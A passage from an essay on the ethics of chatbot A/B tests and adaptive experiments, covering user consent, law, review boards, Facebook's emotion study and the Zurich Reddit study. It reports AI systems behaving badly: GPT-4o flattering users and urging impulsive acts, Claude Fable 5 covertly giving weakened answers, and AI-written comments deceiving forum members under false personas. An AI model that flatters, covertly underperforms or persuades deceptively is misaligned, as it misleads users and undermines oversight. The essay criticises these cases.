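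Suppose version B of the chatbot, with its 60% approval rate, also doubles the monthly rate of serious medication errors from 1 to 2 per 10,000 users, as in the earlier example. The company has a million users and uses Thompson sampling to assign them to A or B. The estimated probability that people prefer B soon gets close to 100%. By the usual long-run approximation, about 700 of the million users get A and the rest get B. About 200 people suffer a serious error, compared with 100 if everyone had used A.

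The company would struggle to notice. The 700 people on A would probably have no errors, which is consistent with any error rate below about 1 in 230. The even split worked out earlier, with 235,000 users in each arm, would probably have revealed the problem while causing 24 extra errors. The algorithm causes about 100 and removes the control group that could have revealed them.

Ratings can't correct this. Even if every victim gave a thumbs-down, two errors per 10,000 users would only lower B's approval rate from 60% to about 59.99%. Many victims will also have rated the answer before they took the medicine. Ratings can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

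The company could subtract a penalty from the score for each known error. B earns 0.1 more approvals per user and causes 0.0001 more errors, so it stays ahead unless the company counts one serious error as worse than 1,000 lost approvals. Most people would probably want a much larger penalty. But with a penalty of 10,000, a single error among B's first 1,000 users would outweigh its lead of about 100 approvals, and the algorithm would swing between versions because of one or two errors.

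London's defence of shifting odds doesn't apply here because it requires every option to stay admissible, and pharmacists who knew the error rates would presumably not recommend B to anyone asking about medicines. The algorithm can't take this into account because it has no data on pharmacists' judgements.

A small group can lose out in the same way. If a new version pleases most people but fails users in acute distress, the algorithm will send nearly everyone to it, including those users. The developer could set the odds separately for each group, as some cancer trials do. Thall and colleagues describe one such trial, of two drug treatments for sarcoma, in which staff often entered patients' details incorrectly. The mistakes substantially changed the odds in two of the four groups. They happened to favour the better treatment, which the researchers put down to "sheer luck". A chatbot company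 would probably make more mistakes, since it has to guess who is in distress.

### Experiments that run themselves

Computer scientists were worrying about automated experiments before today's chatbots existed. *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* (2016) observed that tests meant only to improve a technical system are increasingly experiments on people, including tests run by "explore-exploit algorithms", a term that covers bandit algorithms. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) argued that the particular risks of autonomous experimentation, in which software decides what to try on whom, had received too little attention, although companies were already trying it on a massive scale. The paper said the questions were urgent because large populations depend on services such as transport and health care.

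Ethics review is harder when software changes how users are assigned during a test. Reviewers of an ordinary A/B test can see in advance who will get each version and for how long, but reviewers of a bandit algorithm can approve only the assignment rule, because nobody knows beforehand how many people will get each version. They would need to ask what the score leaves out and what limits should apply to the software regardless of the score.

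Researchers have designed bandit algorithms with such limits, though the limits protect different things. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that wants to try new strategies while always keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline. This protects the company from a costly experiment, but it wouldn't protect users in the medication example, because B is popular. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) comes closer to what users need. Its algorithm must satisfy a separate safety condition at every step with high probability. It starts with only the options already known to be safe and uses the results to identify others.

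That approach requires a way to measure the harm and safe options that provide information about the untested ones. A chatbot company may not have either. Trying many doses of one drug can meet the second condition, since the effects of a low dose help predict those of a slightly higher one. But giving people version A reveals very little about how often version B causes medication errors. To learn that, the company has to give B to many people, and it could never start if it had to rule out any extra errors.

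A cruder limit would probably work better. The company could split users evenly until each version has had enough of them to detect the harms it most fears, with a stopping rule for each harm. In the example, this means 235,000 users on each version. After that, the algorithm could start moving users according to approval ratings. Keeping that many people on A would mean about 23,500 fewer approvals, a small loss for a good chance of preventing 100 medication errors a month. When the versions differ only in tone or layout, the company could let the algorithm run from the start.

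### When the version changes too

Thompson sampling changes how many users get each version, not the versions themselves. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) propose also changing the system itself during use. Hospitals now usually freeze a model before they use it. Under "dynamic deployment", a medical language model would keep learning from patients and staff while in use, and the hospital would continuously monitor the whole system, including the people who use it. The signals could include readmission rates, the time doctors spend on each note, expert review of the model's answers, satisfaction surveys and A/B tests. In response, the hospital might retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, switch to another model or add safeguards.

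Some see a precedent for adaptive randomisation in early drug trials, where researchers have for decades used each patient's reaction to choose the next patient's dose. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A given dose of a drug remains the same treatment over time, so evidence about it accumulates. An updated model, however, may behave differently, so the previous version's safety record doesn't automatically apply to it. Suppose a hospital network treats 5,000 patients a week with a model that changes every Monday. The 30,000 patients needed to find a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 would be spread over six versions of the model.

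Rosenthal and colleagues would judge the system as a whole by outcomes that matter to patients, without trying to trace every cause. Those outcomes are a better target than approval ratings. Judging the system this way would probably catch a steady decline, but a sudden, rare harm could pass before anyone had counted enough cases. They acknowledge that the benefits of continual learning may not justify the risks in surgical robotics, or where no human checks the system's decisions. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review from March 2026, raises the related danger that an update may reach patients before anyone has validated it.

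Dynamic deployment can run with or without a control group. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review from August 2026, distinguishes trials that measure how an AI system affects patients from routine monitoring that shows when a hospital needs a new trial. A hospital whose model keeps learning could do both by keeping a small control group on a frozen version that experts still consider acceptable. It could also return to that version if an update went wrong.

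## Informed consent, notice and ethics review

A hospital that keeps updating its model can tell patients about the updates and ask whether they object. Chatbot companies seldom ask users before running a test. Those users have usually agreed only to the terms of service, by clicking a button when they opened an account.

Informed consent has four parts. The researcher discloses what will happen and what could go wrong, and the participant understands this, agrees voluntarily, and can withdraw later without losing anything. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, quote a similar list from the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who would also give participants someone to contact with questions.

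### What clicking "I agree" covers

Terms of service disclose very little about tests. Someone who reads that a company may use data for "testing" can work out that it runs experiments. But they can't tell that half the people who ask about medicines next week will get a different model, how long the test will last or what might go wrong.

In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in place in November 2025. They note that people tend not to read such terms, that the language is often too difficult for those who do, and that companies revise the terms at irregular intervals. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13, but US research rules would normally require a parent's permission before a 13-year-old took part in a study.

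Whether agreement is voluntary depends on what a person would lose by refusing. In Princeton CITP's *On the Ethics of A/B Testing*, the computer scientist Ed Felten imagines a user called Bob whose employer requires him to use a service. Bob's continued use is evidence only that he would rather put up with the tests than lose his job. Programmers whose companies have chosen a single coding tool are in much the same position.

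Withdrawing from a test is just as difficult, because a user who objects can usually do so only by giving up the product, along with any subscription and saved conversations. The programmer who complained about Anthropic's 40-line plans apparently could not refuse the limit without giving up the tool.

A user who accepts the terms comes closer to permitting the company to change its product than to consenting to an experiment. This hardly matters for some tests, such as Felten's example of a company comparing several shades of blue for its interface, which harms nobody, whatever users agreed to.

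### Facebook's emotion experiment

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts on the site. Adam Kramer, a Facebook data scientist, designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. They wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read one another's posts.

Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. It hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID. Each group had its own control group, from which a similar share of posts was hidden at random. The researchers needed two control groups because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4%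 contained negative ones.

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words and 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words per 1,000 and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effect was about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is very small compared with how much people ordinarily differ.

The users found out, if at all, when the journal *PNAS* published the results in June 2014. The Atlantic called the study a "secret mood manipulation experiment". According to Puschmann and Bozdag, the researchers responded that they had hidden only a small share of posts and that users could still find these on their friends' pages. The researchers added that Facebook always filters the News Feed and that no human had read anyone's posts. Kramer apologised for the distress the study had caused. A group of ethicists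 defended the study and warned that such severe criticism could discourage research.

The claim that Facebook hid very little can't have been true of everyone. In the group that lost positive posts, someone with the highest omission rate would have missed about 42% of all posts in a typical viewing (90% of the 46.8% that were positive). The tiny average effect also doesn't show that nobody was harmed. People qualified for the experiment if they viewed Facebook in English, and the paper describes no screening for age or depression. About 155,000 people in each group posted during the week. If one in 1,000 was in a fragile state, that would be 155 people per group, too few for their reactions to noticeably change the average.

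Kramer and his colleagues wrote that users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". The privacy group EPIC pointed out that the September 2011 version of the policy didn't mention research or testing. Facebook added both words in May 2012, four months after the experiment. The company replied that users had consented whether or not the policy contained the word "research" (Vincent, 2014, *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began*). The word alone wouldn't have told users that Facebook might hide friends' cheerful posts to see whether people became gloomier. The critic Mary DeRosa, quoted by Puschmann and Bozdag, thought some people would knowingly have agreed to the study, but that "it is unlikely that a single one actually did".

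*Emotional Contagion*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, lists the lack of meaningful outside review as the other main complaint about Facebook's experiment. *PNAS* requires researchers to follow the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects. Its editor-in-chief, Verma, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook did not have to follow the rule because it is a private company. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Verma stood by the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

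Retraction Watch quoted Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, as saying that the researchers had reported Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". Yet the paper lists both Cornell researchers among the experiment's designers. If academics help design a test, leave a company to run it and then analyse the results as existing data, their ethics board never examines the part that affects people. Grimmelmann calls this "IRB laundering", after the institutional review boards (IRBs) that approve research in the United States.

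### The Zurich researchers on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich caused similar anger in 2025, although they had gone to an ethics committee first. They tested how well AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that convince them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used multiple accounts to post AI-written replies to 1,061 posts.

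The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the AI saw only the post. For the second, personalised kind, it also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports results for 478 posts, because people had deleted the rest. Personalised replies earned a delta, the forum's marker of a changed view, 18% of the time. Replies based only on the post earned one 17% of the time, and replies in the forum's own style 9%. The rate for human comments was about 3%, but that figure comes from the forum's ordinary traffic, not a randomly assigned group, so the comparison with humans is weaker. The gap between 18% and 17% is well within chance,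 so profiling people without their knowledge brought no measurable gain in persuasion.

Researchers posted AI-generated comments on a Reddit forum without disclosing the use of AI, and wrote some of them in the persona of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but thought the subject important enough to justify it. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, but the forum's members understood harm differently.

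The ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and they didn't follow it. According to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, the researchers had described arguments based on values to the committee, but switched to personalised ones without seeking approval. They also falsely told the profiling model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

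The university at first called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team then decided not to publish.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may go ahead without consent only if the risk is no greater than people face in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the answer is worth the intrusion. Afterwards, they must tell participants what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Researchers who enter a community also need permission from whoever looks after it, as they would from a school's administration, and Hurst thinks Reddit's moderators have that role. She thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably took the Reddit study out of the low-risk category, but doubts she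 would have foreseen this had she sat on the ethics committee.

Facebook's experiment involved far more people and had less outside review than the Zurich experiment. But the Zurich experiment seems to have wronged each person in it more, because its accounts lied to people who wanted a sincere argument, while Facebook hid genuine posts.

### Weaker forms of permission

A company can do less than obtain full consent and still do more than rely on its terms.

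| Form | When users learn of the test | How they can refuse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | Beforehand, without details | By leaving the product | Many never see it |
| Opt-out | Beforehand | By changing a setting | Silence may mean ignorance |
| Opt-in preview | Beforehand | By not joining | Volunteers are unusual users |
| Telling people afterwards | When the test is over | By withdrawing their data | The exposure has already happened |

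The argument for general notice is that people who use a service knowing it runs certain tests have implicitly agreed to them. Felten accepts this only for users who actually know about the tests and could realistically go elsewhere. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's users know, and 70% of those could easily switch. Then only 28% have implicitly consented, and the company can't tell which 28%. In a random sample of 10,000 users, about 7,200 would be taking part without even this weak consent. The company could raise the share who consent by putting the notice where people will see it, and could survey users to check whether they understood it.

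An opt-out lets users who object to testing keep using the product. A chatbot company could offer a single setting that keeps people out of tests and moves them to a new version only after the rollout is complete. But people who never open the settings menu would still be in every test, and they probably include many of the people least able to spot a bad answer. An opt-out is therefore a reasonable safeguard for low-risk tests but a poor one for tests that could affect someone's health.

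An opt-in preview, such as OpenAI's promised alpha phase, comes closest to informed consent, but people can join one without understanding the risks. Users who are told only about the new features haven't given informed consent, so a company that advertises "early access" should also describe the faults it is looking for.

Hancock suggested after the Facebook controversy that companies could tell people about online experiments afterwards, because asking permission for every one was unrealistic. Another scholar, Gray, thought Facebook could have sent participants the results, with links to the posts they had missed. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a message listing the dates when a user had the test version and any faults the company found in it. Someone who asked about a medicine on one of those dates could then check the answer again. Such a message can prevent some harm, though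 it isn't consent, and a company that knows it must send one may think harder about which tests to run.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel raises a problem for even the strongest form of consent. New technology can have hazards that nobody has thought of, and it is hard to see how a person could rationally agree to accept whatever happens. As Puschmann and Bozdag explain his view, it may be better to protect the purposes that consent serves. People should know that they are in an experiment, be told the known risks, be able to withdraw, and learn when it is over. A chatbot company could do all of this even if it could not predict how a new model will fail.

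### Would asking spoil the results?

The usual objection to asking users for consent is that it would bias the results. People who volunteer may differ from people who don't, and people who know they are in a test may behave differently. The Zurich researchers cited the second problem as a reason to distrust earlier studies of AI persuasion, many of which used paid participants who knew that researchers were watching.

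Random assignment among volunteers still gives a sound comparison, but the findings may not apply to other users. Suppose a new version cuts wrong answers by three percentage points for volunteers, who write careful questions, but by only one point for everyone else. A test on volunteers will correctly measure the three-point reduction, but the overall reduction after release will be smaller than the company expected. The company can guard against this by extending the test to other users once the volunteers have found no serious faults.

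Users' awareness of a test is also a smaller problem than it sounds. If the company announces the test but not who has which version, both groups know the same amount, so any effect on their behaviour should mostly cancel out. This may not hold for tests of trust or flattery, because users who are on guard might resist a sycophantic model they would otherwise have liked.

Large companies could probably recruit enough volunteers. If 1% of users volunteered on a service with 500 million, the panel would have 5 million members. The test described earlier, which could detect a doubling of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, needs 470,000 people. At the same rate, a company with 200,000 users would have only 2,000 volunteers, so it has a better excuse for not relying on them, at least when testing for rare harms.

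Other researchers have tested AI persuasion on recruited volunteers who knew they were talking to an AI. Retraction Watch notes that OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from r/ChangeMyView, without experimenting on the forum's members. Neither method measures exactly what happens when an undisclosed AI joins a real argument, but researchers could ask for a good reason why that extra realism is worth the deception. Grimmelmann observes that if the risk of bias were enough to override consent, "informed consent would never be viable".

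The objection that consent requests would tire users is more convincing. People already dismiss cookie banners without reading them, and a company that runs thousands of tests a year would train its users to click "yes". The company could instead ask once, when someone opens an account, about low-risk tests in general, and ask again only before a test with serious stakes. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok, similarly suggested that when a secret is necessary, the people it affects can at least agree beforehand to that type of secret. Members of r/ChangeMyView, for example, could have voted on whether to allow undisclosed AI comments for research. The commenter suspected that most would have said no, and the likelihood that people would refuse is a reason to ask them.

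### People who never used the chatbot

Users' consent can't cover everyone a test affects. A parent may follow a chatbot's advice about a child's fever, or a programmer may use its code in software for a hospital. Someone who posted about a bereavement during the week of the Facebook experiment might also have received fewer condolences because the software hid the post from friends in the experiment.

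Felten thinks a test that poses significant risks to non-participants is unethical even if every participant consents. That seems right if the test adds to those risks. But a new version of a model might reduce them, and a rule against any test with serious consequences for outsiders would stop companies from carefully testing improvements to medical advice.

A company usually can't identify these people, so it can't ask for their consent. If it prepared beforehand and something goes wrong, it can honestly tell the child's parents or the hospital's patients that independent experts considered the version acceptable for this use, that it had set a stopping rule, and that it will investigate their complaint even though they have no account. It can't say that they accepted the risk. When the immediate customer is an organisation, such as a hospital or school, the company can also tell it that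 a test is planned, so that the organisation can refuse or inform the people it serves.

### What the law requires

The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A test of whether one company's new chatbot makes fewer mistakes than its old one may not qualify, because the company wants to know about its own product. If the same company studied whether flattery makes people dependent on chatbots and planned to publish the results, that would look much more like research, even though the risk to users could be identical.

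Most company tests fall outside the Common Rule because it applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to *Redline of Unofficial Final Revised Common Rule* (2017). A company that tests its model with its own money is usually not covered, and a defence contract doesn't change the status of its unrelated consumer tests. When the government revised the rule, it decided against covering even clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). However, the Food and Drug Administration has its own consent rules for trials of medical products, and Maryland requires anyone who does research on people in the state to follow the federal rules, regardless of who funds it.

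Researchers who do come under the rule can sometimes proceed without consent. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* gives the long-standing conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no greater risk than people meet in daily life or routine examinations.
2. The waiver won't adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
3. The researchers couldn't practicably do the research without it.
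4. Where appropriate, they give participants further relevant information afterwards.

The revised rule adds that researchers who use identifiable private information must show that they couldn't practicably do the work without using it in identifiable form. A review board must find that the study meets all the conditions, so the researchers can't grant themselves a waiver.

A chatbot company that adopted these conditions voluntarily could run most of its tests of tone and layout without asking users for consent, but it would need consent to test answers to people in a mental health crisis, because the risk is more than minimal. Facebook might have obtained a waiver for its experiment if a board had judged that a week of altered posts posed only an everyday risk, but it would probably have had to tell users afterwards. The Zurich study would have had difficulty meeting the condition about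 rights and welfare, because it involved lying to people and secretly profiling them.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring consent for product tests, though only for some products. Article 60 lets developers test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. An annex to the Act lists the uses covered, such as screening job applicants, assessing students and judging whether people qualify for credit. The developer must submit a plan to a national authority for approval, which in some countries can be automatic if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and may be extended by up to another six. The developer must protect people made vulnerable by age or disability, report serious incidents, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

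Article 61 requires the developer to obtain consent before the test and give each participant a dated copy. The developer has to explain the following in clear terms:

- the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause
- the conditions, including how long it will last
- the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason
- how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded
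- the test's registration number and whom to contact

Under the Act, law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must not have any negative effect on the people involved. If an employer used an experimental tool to rank CVs, the applicants would presumably have to consent. The Act thus protects some people whom a user's consent does not cover.

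These articles don't cover ordinary chatbot tests. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people ask it about medicines or their marriages, and A/B tests usually take place on products already on the market. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending Article 60 to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The change would help developers of those products run tests, but it wouldn't require chatbot companies to ask their users for consent.

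### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Because there is so little law on the subject, companies largely decide what to tell users about the version they get. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how badly users can react when a company chooses not to tell them. It wasn't an A/B test, but it raised the same question about disclosure.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model was designed to give weaker help with some requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the systems used to train large models. Users would see no sign that an answer had been weakened. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

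Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic had argued that the restriction would keep it from helping the people most willing to break its rules. By the next day the company had decided to make the limits visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

It is hard to see why the limits on AI development had to be secret when Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology were visible from the start. Users who triggered those restrictions saw a notice that a less powerful model would answer. There is a reasonable argument for hiding limits, since someone who sees a refusal knows to rephrase the request, while someone who gets a mediocre answer may give up. But that argument also applies to requests for help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology.

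Hidden limits also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a student asks whether a new training method could work, the software misclassifies the question as advanced AI development, and the model gives a deliberately poor answer. The student may abandon a good idea, believing that was the best answer the model could give. If the limit were visible, the student could ask someone else. Even a user who had read the paragraph about the limits in the 319-page system card couldn't tell which answers were affected.

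In an announced A/B test, a company can temporarily withhold which version a user is getting without misleading anyone, provided both versions really are its best attempts at an answer. It should not deliberately weaken some answers without telling users. It could label both versions "test version" so that nobody sees the wrong model's name. After the test ends, users should be able to look up which version produced each of their answers.

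### Who should review company tests

Facebook's experiment had no meaningful outside review, and the Zurich committee could only give advice. To avoid both problems, a company review board would need outside members and the power to stop a test, like the committee suggested earlier for monitoring harms. It would also need to see the plan before the test starts and approve later changes, so that a team couldn't get permission for one experiment and run another.

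Polonioli and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for companies. They borrow four principles from medical ethics: respect for people's choices, fairness, avoiding harm, and doing good. They expect companies to apply these beyond what the law requires. They are most concerned about "back-end" tests, which change how a system works without changing how it looks. Tests of AI models are nearly always of this kind. Because users can't inspect a new algorithm, Polonioli and colleagues think informed consent should be a priority for back-end tests.

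They also distinguish between testing two models with the same goal and testing models with different goals. Adjusting a model already designed to give accurate answers will probably make it a little better or worse. Replacing it with one designed to keep users subscribed for years could change their experience in ways that are much harder to predict, and calls for more care and disclosure.

Their other proposals include:

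- a review board with both employees and outsiders, for tests that involve more than minimal risk
- published reviews, or at least reviews that the company releases on request
- screening to keep vulnerable people out of tests
- payment, or free access to premium features, for people who take part in risky tests
- an "A/B test card", a short public document based on 15 questions about a test's purpose, design, risks and results

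Besides being fairer to participants, payment would require a company to tell them that they are in a test, and the cost would discourage pointless tests. But payment could also tempt people who need the money to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, as it sometimes does in medical trials.

The weakest part of the plan is an exception meant to prevent delays. If the outside members take too long or don't cooperate, the employees on the board could approve a test by themselves, provided they all agree. That may be harmless for a test with modest risks, but for a test of answers to suicidal users, it would remove the outsiders when they had doubts. A test like that should wait, even if the outside members are slow.

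Their treatment of equipoise is also unclear. They think the medical principle would impede A/B testing if companies took it literally. Under their softened form of it, a test is unfair when there is clear evidence that one version leads to better outcomes "and most users would be indifferent" about which they get. As worded, a test wouldn't count as unfair if users cared a great deal about avoiding the worse version, which can't be the intention. A board would do better to ask whether informed experts disagree about which version is better for the people who will receive it.

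Most tests wouldn't need review, which would limit the delays that companies may object to. If a company ran 10,000 tests a year and 1% of them could seriously affect people's health, safety or livelihood, the board would have about two to consider each week. The company could sort the rest with a short form, and outsiders could check a random sample for risky tests that product teams had described as harmless.

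## What developers owe users when one version is believed riskier

A review board can act on a danger only if someone who notices it speaks up. In April 2025, a team at OpenAI had doubts about a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company released it to everyone anyway, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic.

### Four days in April

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructed the decision for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the update, each trained slightly differently, and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, and the winner was a version that staff came to call HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

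Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also reviewed HH. According to one member, the team said HH felt off because it sounded too eager to keep conversations going and its praise was excessive. The company gave more weight to the usage figures when it made its decision.

According to OpenAI's post of May 2025, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained straight away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had accepted that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

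People mostly joked about the flattery, but OpenAI acknowledged that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

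The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn high ratings. A version trained that way would probably win the test whether or not it served people better.

The speed of the rollout made things worse. OpenAI went from the first users to all of them in two days, which left almost no time to learn anything between stages. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if OpenAI had stopped at 1% over the weekend, about 5 million people would have received HH.

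The earlier version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, which was true compared with HH. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### "Slightly off"

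OpenAI and The New York Times differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company described its choice as one between good test results and a few subjective impressions. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

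Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never used the word in a formal test report. Either account could also be slanted, since a company explaining an embarrassing mistake benefits if the warning sounds vague, and employees looking back after people were hurt may remember it as clearer than it was. Still, three people described the same channel, which is fairly good evidence that it existed. It is less clear whether the people who approved the launch had read it.

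OpenAI had reason to check for sycophancy even without an explicit warning. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. A researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include one. Flattery is one of the first things to check when testers dislike the tone of a model that has just been trained on users' approval.

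### When a worry creates a duty

Freedman gave little moral weight to an investigator's private hunch. On his view, one tester's unease about HH would not have made it wrong to give HH to anyone, as long as informed experts disagreed about it.

Companies have a practical reason not to let a single tester's hunch block a release. If 20 people try a good version and each has a 10% chance of disliking it, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will, so a company that gave every tester a veto would rarely release anything. But a hunch does justify asking the tester to spend an hour trying to get the model to give an answer that shows the fault.

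A specialist team's warning deserves more weight than one doctor's private opinion, which Freedman could discount because the doctor's colleagues had access to the same evidence and remained unconvinced. Nobody outside OpenAI had seen HH before the A/B test, and the users in the test weren't comparing its answers with what a good adviser would have told them. OpenAI's Model Behavior team may have been the only group that was both expert in the model's tone and informed about this version. OpenAI set the team's warning aside because of usage figures, not because other experts were unconvinced.

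The team could have been wrong. Its members were experts in tone rather than mental health, and people who spend years shaping a product's personality may simply dislike change. How much their warning should count depends on how often such warnings are right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 candidate versions are seriously sycophantic, and that the tone team objects to 60 of those 100 and to 135 of the other 900. A version the team objects to then has about a 31% chance of being sycophantic. If sycophantic versions win the A/B test 80% of the time and the others win 50% of the time, 48 of the 60 will win, along with about 68 of the 135. About 42% of the versions that the team objects to and users prefer are therefore sycophantic. On these assumptions, a win in the A/B test is a reason to take the team's warning more seriously.

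The company could find out the real rates by recording each warning, what the team predicted and what happened. It could also measure the behavior the warning describes. Suppose GG praises bad ideas 30% of the time and HH 45%. By the same formula as for rare harms, testing each version on about 160 invented bad ideas would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Outside judges could score the answers without knowing which version produced them. This testing might take a few days and would put no user at risk.

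If the difference in risk is real and concerns people's health, safety or livelihood, the company should hold the riskier version back unless there is reasonable doubt that the measurement reflects what happens to users. If informed experts agree that the version is worse for some group, there is no clinical equipoise for that group's members, and the company should not give them the version.

### What the company then has to do

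Several specific duties follow from the company's basic duty not to knowingly make users worse off in ways that seriously matter:

1. Investigate a specific warning before exposing users. A company can't honestly plead uncertainty about a danger it could cheaply have checked.
2. Leave an inadmissible version out of tests and releases alike.
3. Shield people whom a version puts at particular risk, even if it suits everyone else.
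4. Set the conditions for reversing a rollout beforehand, and choose the version that users will go back to.
5. Tell people when they may have had a harmful version, because they may still be relying on its answers.
6. Repair harm as far as possible. Users who went first carried a risk from which the company and everyone else stood to gain.

OpenAI's record on HH was mixed. It had a warning about the fault but no test for it, so it neglected the first duty. But it reversed the release within days and published an unusually frank explanation. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

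### When the new version looks worse

If the new version is the one believed riskier, users can usually wait for it. Anyone who stayed on GG for another two weeks would have missed some memory improvements and more up-to-date information, which are small losses compared with the possible harm from a model that encourages impulsive decisions. As with the stopping rules described earlier, it makes sense to pause on much weaker evidence than one would need to go ahead.

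If the company's duty is to investigate, one cautious team can't hold up a product forever. Once the 160 questions have been asked and outside judges find no difference, the company has met that duty and may proceed, while watching for the fault the team predicted.

Choosing which version to restore is harder. If GG was also sycophantic, restoring it didn't fully protect the people whom HH endangered. Experts could reasonably have preferred GG for a programmer and an older version for someone who was lonely or delusional. OpenAI could have sent personal conversations to the older version and kept GG for technical work, though software would sometimes have misclassified them. It could also have tried changing GG's standing instructions, as it had done with HH in a single night. If OpenAI had chosen a fallback in advance and tested it for the same faults as the new version, it would not have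 had to make this decision in an emergency.

### When the old version looks worse

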